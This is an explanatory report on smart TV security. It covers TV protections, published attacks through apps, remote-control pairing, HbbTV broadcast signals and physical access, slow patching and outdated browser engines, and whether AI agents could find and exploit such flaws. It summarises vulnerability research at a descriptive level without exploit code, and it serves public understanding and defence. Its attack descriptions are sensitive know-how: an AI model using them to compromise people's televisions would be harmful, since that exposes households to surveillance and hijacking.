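# Smart TV security flaws and whether AI agents could exploit them

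## How a smart TV works and what protects it

A smart TV is a television with a built-in computer, an operating system and an internet connection. It streams video, runs apps and shows web pages, as well as receiving ordinary broadcasts. Smart TVs became the usual kind of television in the late 2010s. A TV box or streaming stick can add the same functions to an older set. Like any networked computer, a smart TV contains software flaws. An attacker who exploits one of these flaws may be able to spy on a household or route strangers' internet traffic through its connection. Finding such flaws and building attacks on them used to take skilled people with specialised tools. AI systems can now do some of this work, which raises the question of how well they could attack televisions, many of which stay in use for years after their last security update.

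### The parts and their protections

A smart TV's hardware resembles that of a modest phone. LG's security document for its televisions (2026) lists a four-core ARM processor, 2 GB of memory, a USB port, an infrared receiver and a network connection as the minimum for the software it describes. The processor runs a kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and controls what each program may access. Drivers connect the kernel to specific hardware, such as the Wi-Fi radio or the video decoder. They often run with the kernel's privileges, so a mistake in a driver can be more serious than one in an app. Manufacturers ship the drivers and operating system together as firmware, the software that comes installed on the device.

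A check at start-up protects this layer. It relies on digital signatures, which are marks on a file that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can verify. The Android Open Source Project's *Android security features* describes a scheme called verified boot, in which a component anchored in the hardware checks the first program to load, that program checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Roku, which makes streaming players and the software for many brands of TV, uses a comparable check and gives each device its own keys at the factory. These checks establish that the code came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since, but they don't catch mistakes in the maker's own code.

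Many chips also contain a secure zone, a small separate system whose contents the main operating system cannot read. Samsung (2026) lists one among its displays' protections, along with an additional vault for sensitive data on selected models. These measures serve film owners as well as viewers. Roku's account of its security focuses on the film owners, who want to prevent copying.

The main operating systems are Tizen on Samsung sets, webOS on LG sets, Google TV on sets from Sony, TCL and others, Roku's system, and Amazon's Fire TV. All of them use Linux or its kernel, but the software built on top differs a good deal. The name "Fire TV" covers two systems. Amazon's *Fire OS Overview* describes Fire OS as a fork (a separately maintained version) of Android, with Amazon's services in place of Google's. Some newer sticks run Vega, a Linux-based system without Android, and according to T3's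 *Amazon chooses nuclear option for Fire TV Sticks* all future sticks will. A finding about "Fire TV" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system the researchers tested. The version matters too, but an old version number is weak evidence of danger because a maker can add recent security fixes to an older version. For example, a Xiaomi set that Amazon lists for 2026 runs a Fire OS built on Android 11, which dates from 2020.

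The operating system's chief defence is to keep programs apart, each in an enclosure called a sandbox. Android runs each app as if it were a separate user of the computer, and one app cannot read another's files unless the developer shares them, as the Android Open Source Project's *System and kernel security* explains. Tizen also has sandboxes, and *Attack surface analysis of the Tizen OS* (2015) found no programs in the system that run with their owner's higher privileges no matter who starts them. That analysis is old, but the Tizen 10 specification for televisions names the same access-control technology. Roku apps run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and can use only the functions Roku makes available to them.

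A smart TV's protections share the principle of limited privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. An intruder would prefer root, the highest level of control over a device's operating system. On Android, even root has limits, because the system applies its access rules to root processes.

Apps carry signatures, as firmware does. Android and Roku require developers to sign their apps, and Tizen requires two signatures on every package, including the author's. A signature identifies an app's source and exposes tampering, but Roku leaves developers to test whether an app works properly. Makers also restrict where apps can come from. LG's *Smart TV (webOS26)* describes support for installing apps from trusted sources such as the company's own store, and Vega sticks do not allow side loading, which means installing apps from elsewhere.

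LG has added a check for native apps, which run directly on the operating system, whereas many webOS apps are essentially web pages. When a native app starts, webOS pauses it, computes a fingerprint of its files and compares the result with a stored list. If the two differ, the app does not run. LG submitted this monitor for evaluation at the second-lowest of seven assurance levels, and its document excludes the TV's other security functions from the evaluation. Samsung's certification similarly focuses on kernel monitoring, phishing-site blocking and signature checking. Such certificates are decent evidence that the named functions exist and work, but poor evidence about the rest of the television.

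The browser is harder to contain because it exists to run code written by strangers. It has its own sandbox and keeps websites apart from one another. Browser software also runs behind many apps and the broadcast receiver. In much of Europe, broadcasters use HbbTV, a standard that joins broadcasting to the internet. ITU (2014), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes how a viewer presses the red button on the remote to open the broadcaster's online portal. IEEE's *Hbbtv Standards* explains that the broadcast signal carries the address of a web application, which the television automatically fetches and launches over the picture. The HbbTV Association's *HbbTV Overview* notes that some cable operators leave out the table that carries this information, so the service does not start. The protections here are the difficulty of getting a false signal into someone's receiver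 and whatever the browser's sandbox can contain.

Televisions also accept commands from an infrared remote, often a Bluetooth remote, and a phone app on the home Wi-Fi. Bluetooth remotes and phone apps normally require pairing, for instance by typing in a code that appears on the screen. Ordinary infrared needs no pairing and relies on the sender being in sight of the set. Because all these channels control the same device, it is a mistake to judge each one alone. *EvilScreen Attack* (2022), for example, used several types of remote control together to get around a television's protections.

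The maker's servers deliver apps and updates to the television over encrypted connections. LG's server also collects reports of native apps that the launch monitor has blocked, and it can switch the monitor on or off. The television's security therefore depends partly on the security of the maker's servers.

The last protection is the home router, which normally blocks incoming connections that no device in the home has requested. A stranger on the internet therefore cannot simply contact a television, however flawed its software. The router does not stop connections that the television opens itself, to a website or an app's server, and it usually does little about traffic between devices in the same home. Some routers will also accept incoming connections from the internet if a device in the home asks them to. Router blocking is still a large obstacle to mass attacks, but a laboratory test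 that starts on the same network as the television does not have to get past it.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Suppose a programmer at a television maker writes the code that reads subtitle files and forgets to check a size. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the device's security rules should forbid. The code ships on a million sets, and nobody notices the flaw for three years.

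A researcher then finds the flaw. For now it is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet had the chance to issue a fix. A malformed subtitle file may only crash the video player, so the researcher still has to work out how to make the player run chosen instructions. A working way of using a vulnerability is called an exploit, and many vulnerabilities never get one.

In this case the exploit works, and the researcher's code runs inside the video player's sandbox with the player's privileges. This limited access is called a foothold, and an attacker may try to use it to gain more. The code cannot read other apps' data or change the firmware. Gaining root access would take a second vulnerability, perhaps in a driver, and a second exploit. The protections described above mostly work this way, so that one flaw is not enough to take over the TV.

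A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the maker and commonly sets a date for publishing the details. The security firm Recurity Labs, for example, reported two flaws to LG in November 2021 with a 90-day deadline (*webOS Revisited*, 2022). An earlier Roku procedure allowed 30 days to acknowledge a report and up to 90 to fully mitigate the flaw. Roku now takes reports through Bugcrowd, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies.

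If the maker finishes a patch in time and the flaw gets a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, it becomes an N-day, meaning a publicly known vulnerability that remains open on devices without the patch. Publication helps owners who update but puts the rest at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old firmware with the new to see what changed.

A television may not get a fix for an N-day until years after the flaw became public. According to Roku's update history, its November 2025 release fixed seven flaws with catalogue numbers from 2020 to 2023, and its January 2025 release fixed one numbered in 2016. The history doesn't show whether anyone could have exploited these flaws on a Roku device, and a flaw in shared software is often harmless in a particular product.

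A patch protects a television only once it is installed. Amazon updates most Fire devices automatically, but not all at the same time, and a set that is offline gets no updates. Makers also supply security updates only during a set's support period, which is up to five years for LG's 2026 sets. A flaw found in the subtitle reader after that would stay unpatched for as long as the television lasts.

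### Three classes of device

Reports of hacked "TVs" mix products with very different defences. Companies such as Samsung, LG and Sony sign and update the firmware on their brand-name smart TVs. Certified streaming sticks and boxes have similar backing. Uncertified TV boxes are mostly cheap devices that run open-source Android without Google's approval, often under unfamiliar brand names.

This approval is called Play Protect certification. Google's *Play Protect Certified Android devices* says that a device must pass tests of Android's security and permissions model, have recent security updates and ship without pre-installed malware. Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status* warns that an uncertified device may never get system updates and that any Google apps on it are unlicensed. Some people confuse certification with the similarly named Play Protect scanner, which looks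 for harmful apps on a device already in use. The scanner is on by default, and an owner can turn it off without affecting certification.

A TV box's packaging doesn't reliably show whether Google has certified it. According to 9to5Google, Google has acknowledged that some boxes marketed as "Android TV" run only the open-source code, and that these can include even Google's app store without a licence. Roku players and Amazon's sticks also lack Google's certification, because they don't use Google's services, but each has a known company behind its software and store. This report therefore groups them with the certified devices when weighing evidence.

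The BadBox 2.0 botnet, a group of hijacked devices that criminals controlled together, shows how the classes of device get blurred. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) called it the largest known botnet of "internet-connected TVs", but counted over 10 million uncertified devices running open-source Android. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) listed streaming devices alongside digital projectors, picture frames and car entertainment systems, and explained that criminals infected them before sale or through apps that owners had to download during set-up. Criminals need no exploit when a device arrives with malware installed, so the 10 million figure reflects a corrupt supply chain rather than the number of brand-name televisions whose defences failed.

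The division between classes is not perfect. Fox News reported that after German authorities disrupted the original BadBox malware in 2024, it reappeared on nearly 200,000 devices, including Yandex televisions and Hisense phones. A shared operating system name can also be misleading. Tom's Guide's *Samsung Smart TVs, Watches Full of Security Holes (Report)* noted that Tizen also ran on Samsung's watches, cameras and some phones. Samsung builds a different variant for each kind of product, so a flaw in the watch variant may be in software that the televisions never contained.

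### AI agents and the five steps

An AI language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act, read the results and decide what to do next. The software and tools that make this connection are called the harness.

Amazon's *Getting started with Vega OS development* (2026) describes a developer connecting an AI coding assistant to Amazon's Fire TV tools and asking it, in plain English, to make a simple app. The assistant proposes a command, waits for approval, then starts a simulated Fire TV, builds and installs the app, and reports that it is running. When the developer asks which devices are connected, the assistant finds a real Fire TV and, on request, installs the app there too. The developer has authorised all of this, and no protection has failed. But with other tools and another goal, an agent could use the same loop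 of acting and reading results to search for vulnerabilities. What an agent can do depends on the model and on its harness, the software that lets the model run commands. Without a way to run anything on the television, the same model could only offer advice.

"Could an AI agent exploit smart TVs?" bundles together several tasks that can succeed or fail separately. Criminals who infect boxes before sale have no need to find a flaw, and a researcher with a television on the desk has no need to get past anyone's router. It helps to split the question into five steps:

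1. Finding a flaw: identifying a vulnerability, new or already public, that is present in the device's software.
2. Turning it into an exploit: producing a method that works on the real device and gives at least a foothold.
3. Reaching the device: delivering the exploit to a television in somebody's home, from wherever the attacker is.
4. Repeating this across many models: making the attack work on other chips, firmware versions and brands.
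5. Keeping control: retaining access through restarts and updates, and despite efforts to remove it.

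## Security flaws found in smart TVs

Researchers have broken into branded smart TVs through apps, remote-control functions and the broadcast signal. A 2017 leak revealed that an intelligence agency also had a tool for breaking into them. Humans did all of this work. Apart from the 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked a Samsung TV, it is the best guide to how well branded sets resist attack.

Most researchers tested sets in their own laboratories, so their results show what was possible, not what criminals did. The mass infections of recent years mostly hit cheap TV boxes. The cases also differ in the access an attacker needed, which matters as much as the effect. A flaw that gives root access to someone in the same room is less useful to a criminal than a less severe flaw that works on any set in the world.

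### Apps and operating systems

In 2015, Niemietz, Somorovsky and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany examined how television apps handle passwords and other private data. In *Not so Smart*, they tested a Samsung television, a Grundig television and three devices that add apps to an ordinary set: the Apple TV, Google's Chromecast and Amazon's Fire TV. They tried eavesdropping on the internet traffic of all five devices. On the Samsung television only, they also tried plugging in a storage device, as an intruder might in a hotel room or shop, and attacking through a malicious app that the owner is led to run.

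Across the five devices, 44 apps had a login, and eight of these sent the login details without encryption. Four were on the Samsung set, three on the Grundig and one on the Apple TV. This is an elementary mistake, but the proportions don't mean much because the samples were small and consisted mostly of popular or pre-installed apps on the German market. To exploit the mistake, an attacker had to read the traffic while the owner was logging in. The researchers used an unencrypted Wi-Fi network, where anyone in range can do this. A password-protected home network would have made it harder.

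In the worst leak, a music video app on the Samsung set regularly sent the owner's Samsung account name and password, unencrypted, to a market research company. The researchers could use these details to open the account's services for finding a lost phone, managing health data and storing tickets. The same app encrypted its traffic on the Apple TV.

The malicious app was more serious because it bypassed the sandbox. Niemietz and colleagues showed that once the owner started an app on the Samsung set, it could read the television's whole file system, including Wi-Fi passwords and account details. They also extracted secret credentials that Samsung's apps use to identify themselves to services such as Facebook and eBay. Millions of Samsung sets shared the same credentials, so an attacker who stole them from one television could have impersonated the apps on the others.

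For legal reasons, the researchers did not try to place such an app in Samsung's store, so they could not tell whether the company would have caught it. Without the store, an attacker would have had to persuade the TV's owner to download the app, copy it to a storage device and plug that into the set. The researchers informed the manufacturers of the flaws they found.

Samsung's later televisions run the Tizen operating system. In April 2017, an Israeli researcher, Amihai Neiderman, told the news site Motherboard that he had found 40 previously unknown flaws in Tizen, which then ran on at least 30 million Samsung televisions. *Samsung TVs Reportedly Ship With Major Hacking Flaws* (Reisinger, 2017) reports that Neiderman had studied the system for eight months and blamed many of the flaws on coding errors that Samsung's testing had missed. An attacker who knew the flaws could supposedly take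 complete control of a television remotely.

This is the most alarming claim about branded televisions from those years, and one of the least documented. Reisinger does not separate the flaws that affected televisions from those in Samsung's watches and phones. A count of flaws also does not show how many an attacker could exploit. Neiderman was discussing the flaws with Samsung, but the company had not told him whether or when it would fix them.

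### Control interfaces

A television has to accept commands from outside, so its remote-control functions are an obvious place to look for flaws. Consumer Reports (2018), the American product-testing organisation, tested sets from Samsung, TCL, LG, Sony and Vizio. It found flaws in the Samsung sets and in the Roku system, which ran on sets from TCL and other brands and on Roku's own streaming players. The flaws let a "relatively unsophisticated hacker" change channels, turn up the volume, play YouTube videos and disconnect the set from the Wi-Fi.

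The attacker could do this over the web from thousands of miles away, but could not spy on the owner or steal information. Consumer Reports' announcement does not explain how the commands got past the home router. They probably relied on a device in the home, such as a phone or laptop that had opened a malicious page. The announcement includes no reply from Samsung or Roku and mentions no fix.

*EvilScreen Attack*, a 2022 study, tested one TV each from Samsung, TCL, Hisense, Xiaomi, Sony, Skyworth, LeTV and Konka, and found all eight vulnerable to an attack that combined several kinds of remote control. The attack required no exploitable flaw in the operating system and no malicious app on the TV. It relied on the TVs accepting commands from almost anything that imitated a remote control.

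The attack had three stages. The attacker first used infrared or Bluetooth, which had weak protection or none, to get onto the same network as the television. A fake remote then paired with the set, and the attacker could use functions the maker had intended for its own phone app. All eight sets tested were vulnerable, but the possible harm varied. Six accepted the fake remote without showing anything on the screen and let the researchers capture whatever the owner was watching. The Hisense and Konka sets also downloaded and installed a malicious app from an address the researchers supplied. Samsung's and Sony's sets had no screen-capture function to abuse.

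The attacker needed to be close to the television, which is easy in a shopping centre. For a private home, the researchers imagined someone hiding a small device outside the door, or hijacking another gadget indoors and using it as a relay. Most smart TVs keep running when they appear to be off, so the attack could take place at night. *EvilScreen Attack* puts the number of affected sets at 200 million, but that figure is based on the manufacturers' shipments, and the researchers tested only eight models. They reported their findings to all the makers, but only Xiaomi had confirmed them by the time the paper was submitted.

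The security firm Bitdefender reported four flaws in webOS, the operating system on LG's televisions, to LG on 1 November 2023. Bitdefender's *Vulnerabilities Identified in LG WebOS* (2024) describes a mistake in the pairing check of the service that lets LG's phone app control the television. It let an attacker become a trusted user without entering the PIN from the screen and without any action by the owner. The other three flaws let such a user pass commands to the operating system because the software did not check its input. Two of these gave root access, and the third gave nearly the same powers. Bitdefender tested four televisions running webOS versions 4 to 7 and confirmed the pairing flaw on all of them.

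LG confirmed the flaws within two weeks, asked for more time in December and released a patch on 22 March 2024, 142 days after Bitdefender reported them. Bitdefender waited until April to publish its findings. SecurityWeek's *Thousands of LG TVs Possibly Exposed to Remote Hacking* noted that automatic updates might have delivered the patch to many sets by then.

LG intended this service for the home network only. But when Bitdefender searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, it found over 91,000 devices that exposed the service to the internet. According to SecurityWeek, more than 47,000 of them were in South Korea, 7,500 in Hong Kong and 6,800 in the United States. An attacker could have contacted these devices without first getting into the home network.

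The figure counts televisions that a stranger could contact over the internet. Some of them may have had the patch or run a version without the flaws, and Bitdefender did not report breaking into any. The figure is still the best evidence that home routers do not protect every television.

Researchers found more ways to attack LG TVs after the patch. At TyphoonPWN 2025, a hacking contest, a competitor demonstrated another way to take over an LG TV from the local network. At the 2026 contest, held in Seoul in May, an anonymous researcher combined three more flaws and came third in the category for LG's webOS. According to The Hacker News' *LG Smart TVs Vulnerable to Pre-Auth Root Takeover From Local Network* (2026), this attack also gave root access to anyone on the same network, with no PIN and no action by the owner. The software had again failed to properly check who was making a request,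 where an app was going, and the input a system service received.

The contest attack worked on two models running one firmware version, and it is unknown whether it affects others. LG had issued a fix by the time the details came out in October 2026, and The Hacker News knew of no attacks on TV owners. Owners who cannot update have no workaround.

The flaws found in LG's sets don't show that they are worse than other makers' sets, because a contest with a category for webOS gives researchers a reason to study webOS. But fixing individual flaws did not make local network access safe, since contest entrants in 2025 and 2026 found different flaws from those Bitdefender found in 2023.

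### Broadcast signals

An attacker can reach a smart TV through its aerial without going through the home network, as all the attacks on control interfaces must, because an HbbTV broadcast can make a set open a web application automatically. *Threats and Limitations of Terrestrial Broadcast Attacks* (Michéle, Peña and Angueira, 2018) points out that DVB, the family of digital broadcasting standards underlying HbbTV, does not require proof that a signal comes from the real broadcaster. An attacker with a strong enough transmitter can therefore replace the broadcast and send an application of their choice.

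*From the Aether to the Ethernet* (Oren and Keromytis, 2014) examined the HbbTV specifications and real systems that used them, and concluded that the standard combined broadcast and internet content insecurely. The paper drew wide attention to this weakness. According to ITPro's *Smart TVs vulnerable to "red button" hacking*, an attacker with an inexpensive antenna could make televisions send messages, search the home network for other vulnerable devices or attack targets across the internet. The attacker would not need a server or even an internet address, and Oren and Keromytis warned that such attacks would be hard to detect and prevent.

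Physics Today's *Smart TVs vulnerable to hack via radio* (2014) reported a claim that an attacker with a large enough antenna in a densely populated area could hijack thousands of sets. It also reported that the organisation that oversees HbbTV had doubts about the threat.

In 2017 Rafael Scheel, a consultant at the Swiss security company Oneconsult, showed that an attacker could gain root access to a smart TV through a broadcast signal. The Next Web reported that he did this on a couple of Samsung sets with a cheap transmitter, and that switching off their internet connection would not have protected them. Hackaday's *Remotely Get Root On Most Smart TVs With Radio Signals* (2017) explains that his method relied on widely known flaws in the TVs' browsers. The transmitter had to be in range for the initial attack, but afterwards the attacker could control the set from anywhere in the world.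 The malicious code survived restarts and factory resets.

That persistence is unusual among these tests, most of which stopped once the researchers had control. It is less clear how many televisions are vulnerable. Oneconsult's *Smart TV Hacking*, the web page for Scheel's talk, described about 90% of the televisions sold in recent years as potential victims of similar attacks. The reported demonstration involved only a couple of sets from one maker, so it doesn't show that the same attack would work on all of them. An attack through known browser flaws also requires a set on which those flaws are unpatched.

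Michéle and colleagues built their own broadcast attack, in which a malicious HbbTV application gained permanent system-level access to a television in under ten seconds. They found that the attack's range was severely limited. *Threats and Limitations of Terrestrial Broadcast Attacks* describes this finding as contradicting earlier publications.

When a receiver picks up two signals on the same frequency, it can decode one properly only if that signal is stronger than the other by a certain margin. An attacker's signal must therefore exceed the real broadcast by that margin at the victim's aerial. Signals weaken quickly with distance, and in open air, reaching twice as far takes about four times the power. It is therefore much easier to target the flat next door than a whole district, where the attacker would have to compete with a broadcaster's mast across the entire area.

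This argument makes the 2014 estimate of thousands of sets look doubtful as a general rule, though an attacker could presumably reach further where the real signal is weak. The flaw is still a risk, but more from a neighbour or someone parked outside than from a mass attack.

Standards bodies responded with an extension in early 2017 meant to stop attacks through interactive applications. *Smart TVs* (2018), a study of the security of terrestrial broadcasting, found several shortcomings in it. Oneconsult later reported that the DVB Steering Board had approved changes to the specifications to counter interception attacks. Such changes can protect televisions already in use only if the makers update them.

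### Physical access

The best-known attack on a smart TV is "Weeping Angel", a CIA tool that could turn a Samsung television into a listening device. WikiLeaks published documents about it in 2017. *Smart Homes* (Hall, Maglaras and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool's "Fake-Off" mode, which turned off the screen and status lights so that the television appeared to be off. A microphone, located in the remote control according to the paper, stayed on and could record conversations in the room.

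Hall and colleagues class this as a physical attack. Someone had to reach the television in person, which rules out attacking sets in large numbers but suits an agency interested in one particular room. The leak is good evidence that the CIA thought such a tool worth building, but weaker evidence of how much the agency used it. Hall and colleagues name no target and don't mention a reply or a fix from Samsung.

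Weeping Angel showed that once an intruder controls a TV's software, a dark screen and an unlit standby light don't prove that the TV is off, because the software controls both.

### The 2026 dispute over LG sets

Gamers Nexus, an outlet known for testing computer hardware, raised the same concern on 6 September 2026 in a two-hour video about LG televisions. It had worked with another technology outlet, Level1Techs, and with independent security researchers. Its main claim was that LG's televisions could be used to eavesdrop, partly because of their advertising features.

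The video complained about what the televisions do by design and what an intruder could do with them. *LG TV flaws could let attackers listen in, even in standby mode* (Arntz, 2026) reports that, by design, the televisions collect the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, identify phones, printers and other devices on the home network, and use automatic content recognition, which matches samples of what is on the screen against a database to identify programmes and adverts. The testers also showed a compromised television capturing sound through its microphone while appearing to be off. They showed one storing sound while disconnected from the internet, and retrieved the recording once the connection was back.

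deCourville (2026), in *Your LG TV Could Let Attackers Spy On You*, adds that the testers worked on an LG G5 and used an interception attack, in which the attacker gets between the television and the server it is talking to. According to the video, a hacker in control of the set could also take sound from an HDMI input or a USB webcam, even if the owner had disabled the television's own microphone. The testers had reported flaws to LG that allowed an attacker to run code on the television remotely, and they withheld the details while LG dealt with them. This is normal practice, but it means that outsiders could not check the most important part of the claim.

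LG rejected the allegations within days, telling the Australian magazine Information Age that its televisions do not continuously record conversations. It said they process voice data only when someone holds down the voice button on the remote, or says a wake phrase such as "Hi LG" after switching on the hands-free feature. According to LG, the set listens for the phrase locally and deletes the sound immediately. The company also said that content recognition is optional and that searching for nearby devices is ordinary behaviour for a smart TV.

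Gamers Nexus accused LG of lying. Information Age's *‘They’re lying’: LG denies ‘spy TV’ claims* (2026) reports Gamers Nexus's complaint that LG "did not once" address the security flaws in its response, or explain whether it was patching them. The complaint was fair, because LG had answered a question about its own conduct, while the more serious demonstration concerned what an intruder could do. Both sides could be right, because a television may record nobody in normal use and still have a microphone that a hacker can switch on.

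The independent evidence on LG's own conduct is thin and leans somewhat in the company's favor. *GamersNexus and LG* (Drastic Actions, 2026), a post on a personal blog, examines the log entries shown in the video, including one with a made-up social security number. The entries contained search results for the spoken phrases, so the blogger inferred that the testers had started a voice search and the television had logged it. That would be untidy, but it would not be constant recording. This is one person's reading of a few frames of video, though anyone can check it.

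Notebookcheck, a technology news site, found that LG's terms of use partly contradicted its statement, and that the company had not responded to the allegation that it stores voice commands unencrypted on its servers. BGR's *Is Your LG TV Listening To Conversations?* reports that after Texas sued LG, the company changed its terms to make owners responsible for getting their visitors' consent to voice recording. LG again insisted that any such features were optional. Terms like these show what a company wants permission to do, but they don't establish that its televisions record people all day.

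The testers have a stronger case that an intruder could listen in, although none of these accounts includes an independent repeat of the sound recording. The contest attack that came to light in October gave root on two LG models other than the G5, and Bitdefender had earlier gained root on four models. Outsiders had therefore shown repeatedly that an attacker on the home network could take over an LG set. From there, it is not much harder to use the microphone, as Weeping Angel demonstrated on a Samsung. It is still unknown whether the flaws that Gamers Nexus reported are among those LG has since fixed, and how close an attacker would have to be to use them.

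### How close the attacker had to be

Of the twelve attacks in the table below, two worked from anywhere on the internet, according to the people who found them. Neither is a documented takeover. The attack Consumer Reports found could only annoy the owner, and Neiderman claimed complete control without a public demonstration that others could judge.

Seven attacks required the attacker to be at the set, within radio range or on the same network. One of these, Bitdefender's, might also have worked over the internet on some of the sets that Shodan found. Two attacks required intercepting the TV's traffic, and one required a malicious app that the owner would normally have had to install by mistake.

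An attack that requires being on the same network as the television can be launched from another country, but the attacker must first hijack another device in the home, such as a laptop or camera. In none of the documented cases did anyone take over a branded television from the open internet while it was behind an ordinary router and nothing else in the home was compromised.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect |
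|---|---|---|
| Niemietz and colleagues, eavesdropping, 2015 | Able to read the device's internet traffic | Login details from some apps |
| Niemietz and colleagues, malicious app, 2015 | Owner runs the app, or attacker plugs in storage | All files on a Samsung set, including passwords |
| Neiderman's Tizen flaws, 2017 | Internet (claimed) | Complete control (claimed) |
| Consumer Reports, 2018 | Internet | Changing channels and volume, playing videos, cutting off Wi-Fi |
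| *EvilScreen Attack*, 2022 | Nearby, or a relay device | Control of the set; screen capture on six of eight |
| Bitdefender, 2023–24 | Same network, or internet if the set is exposed | Root |
| LG contest entries, 2025 and 2026 | Same network | Root |
| Oren and Keromytis, 2014 | Transmitter in range | Malicious web applications on the set |
| Scheel, 2017 | Transmitter in range | Root, surviving a factory reset |
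| Michéle and colleagues, 2018 | Transmitter at short range | Permanent system-level access |
| Weeping Angel, disclosed 2017 | Physical access | Sound recording while the set seems off |
| Gamers Nexus on LG, 2026 | Interception of the set's traffic; full details withheld | Sound recording while the set seems off |

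## Why smart TVs stay unpatched

LG took 142 days to patch the flaws that Bitdefender reported in 2023, and that fix had a fairly direct route because the flaws were in LG's own remote-control software. Much of the software in a television comes from other companies or from volunteers. A fix for that software may have to pass through several organisations before it reaches a set in someone's home, and it can stall at any of them.

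### The route of a fix

Suppose volunteers fix a flaw in an open-source program that reads image files. They publish the new version at once, which also reveals the flaw to attackers. Before a television maker can use the fix, it has to notice that its firmware contains the program, which may have come inside a larger package from another supplier.

Makers of home devices are often slow at this step. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices*, a 2022 study, looked at the version numbers that devices reveal in their internet traffic. Some devices were running copies of cURL, a common open-source program for transferring data, that were 80 releases behind the latest and about 12 years old on average. The study covered home devices in general, so it does not show how far behind televisions are.

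A fix for the kernel or a driver often depends on the company that makes the television's main chip. Chip suppliers typically give TV makers a version of the Linux kernel adapted to the chip, along with drivers that the TV maker may be unable to rewrite. When the kernel's developers fix a flaw in their current version, someone has to port the fix to the older, adapted version. The TV maker could move the set to a newer kernel instead, but that may require new drivers, and a supplier has little reason to write them for a chip it no longer sells. A television can therefore get new menus and apps while still running a kernel from when its chip was new.

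If the flaw is in the maker's own code, the patching process usually starts with an outside researcher, who needs a contact at the company to report it to. For *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, 2026), Consumer Reports searched for security contacts at 80 makers of smart home products. It found none at 11, including the television maker Vizio, which had also lacked one in the two previous years. Another 16 had a contact but no formal programme for handling reports.

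The maker then has to test the new firmware. A faulty update could stop films from playing or the television from starting, and the tests have to cover different chips, tuners and regional apps. LG's upgrade to webOS 26 shows how long a large maker can take to update its range. ChannelNews' *LG Begins webOS 26 Rollout For Older TVs* reports that the 2025 G5 sets got it first, and that sets from 2022 to 2024 were due to follow later in 2026 or in early 2027, depending on model and region. According to ChannelNews' *LG To Upgrade WebOS For OLED & LCD TVs*, LG had earlier said that older sets would get new versions about a year late, to make sure they ran well on the older hardware. A maker can send out an urgent patch faster than these feature upgrades, but if it runs several versions of its system at once, it may have to prepare the same patch several times.

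Even the model year is an unreliable guide to which webOS version an LG television runs. The American public broadcaster PBS warns viewers that some of LG's 2022 televisions cannot update to webOS 23. *Are the documented model year / Web OS version couplings reliable?*, a post on LG's developer forum, cites a 2021 model that ran webOS 4, which LG's own table assigns to 2018 and 2019. LG also supplies webOS to other television brands and launched a new version for them in June 2025. A fix for one of those sets may need work by both LG and the brand.

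The last step is installation. Samsung's sets can update themselves, but the owner can switch this off, and a set that is never online has to be updated from a USB stick. A new television can also be out of date when it is sold. LG tells owners they may have to install the latest security patches during set-up.

### Old browsers in new televisions

The delay is easiest to see in the browser, because makers publish which version they use. LG and Samsung both build on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Chromium's engine is the part that reads and runs web pages. The table combines LG's *Web API and Web Engine* and Samsung's *Web Engine Specifications* with Chrome's release date for each version.

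| Model year | LG | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Chromium 68 (July 2018) | Chromium 69 (September 2018) |
| 2021 | Chromium 79 (December 2019) | Chromium 76 (July 2019) |
| 2022 | Chromium 87 (November 2020) | Chromium 85 (August 2020) |
| 2023 | Chromium 94 (September 2021) | Chromium 94 (September 2021) |
| 2024 | Chromium 108 (November 2022) | Chromium 108 (November 2022) |

Every engine in the table was more than a year old when its model year began. Chrome on a laptop gets a new version every few weeks, and each one typically fixes security flaws that then become public.

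As with operating systems, an old version number is only weak evidence of danger. In *Shiny Shells, Rusty Cores*, Franken, Claeys and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers, mostly recruited in Belgium, to open a test page in the browsers built into their televisions, e-readers, games consoles and cars. The volunteers enrolled 53 different products. The median browser was 1.27 years old when its product went on sale, which is close to what the makers' tables imply.

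The browsers generally enforced the standard rules that keep websites apart. But the researchers also examined some outdated products, including a television released in January 2021 with a browser engine from December 2019, and reproduced publicly known vulnerabilities in them. This is better evidence than a version number, although taking over a television would still require several more steps.

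Franken and colleagues could compare different software versions for only 13 products. In those, the makers seemed to update the browser only as part of a major software upgrade. An owner could therefore install every available update and still have an old browser, and the researchers warn that frequent updates may give a false sense of security. They suggest that some makers don't know about the problem and others don't care. Another obstacle is that replacing the browser engine can break features that have little to do with browsing, because on many devices the same engine draws the menus and runs the apps.

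The browser that opens HbbTV applications, the web pages that broadcasters attach to their channels, can be even older. netidee's *New Platform, Old Issues* (2025) describes tests of three televisions made between 2017 and 2024, one of which had a browser engine based on Chrome 55, from 2016. Public databases list over 2,000 vulnerabilities for that version, though many may not work against a television. More importantly, the engine did not change when the maker upgraded the firmware from Android 9 to Android 11, and the researchers' attacks through HbbTV still worked. An ordinary browser from the television's app store does get updates, but the television doesn't use it for broadcast applications.

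Makers can replace a TV's browser after sale. In 2021 LG offered a new browser for its 2018 to 2020 models, of which it had shipped about 70 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics Upgrades 70 Million webOS TVs with Latest Browser*. LG said this was the first time it had upgraded the browser in its TVs. Owners had to open the browser and download the new version, so probably well under 70 million TVs got it.

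### How long makers promise updates

TV makers advertise two kinds of support that are easy to confuse. Feature upgrades bring a new version of the operating system, with new menus and apps. Security updates fix flaws, and a maker may promise them for a shorter time than feature upgrades.

| Maker | Feature upgrades | Security updates |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Up to seven years from the launch year, for sets from 2023 onwards | At least three years from launch |
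| LG | Five years, including the version installed at the factory | At least two years from launch; critical fixes for up to five years where possible |

A badge on Samsung's *One UI Tizen* page advertises seven years of upgrades, but the page's description of security features guarantees security updates for at least three years. The upgrades include security improvements, so a 2024 set may well get fixes until 2030, the last year that Samsung promises upgrades for it. In an earlier notice, *SmartTV software updates* (2022), Samsung also set the minimum at three years and said it would aim to supply critical patches after that where possible.

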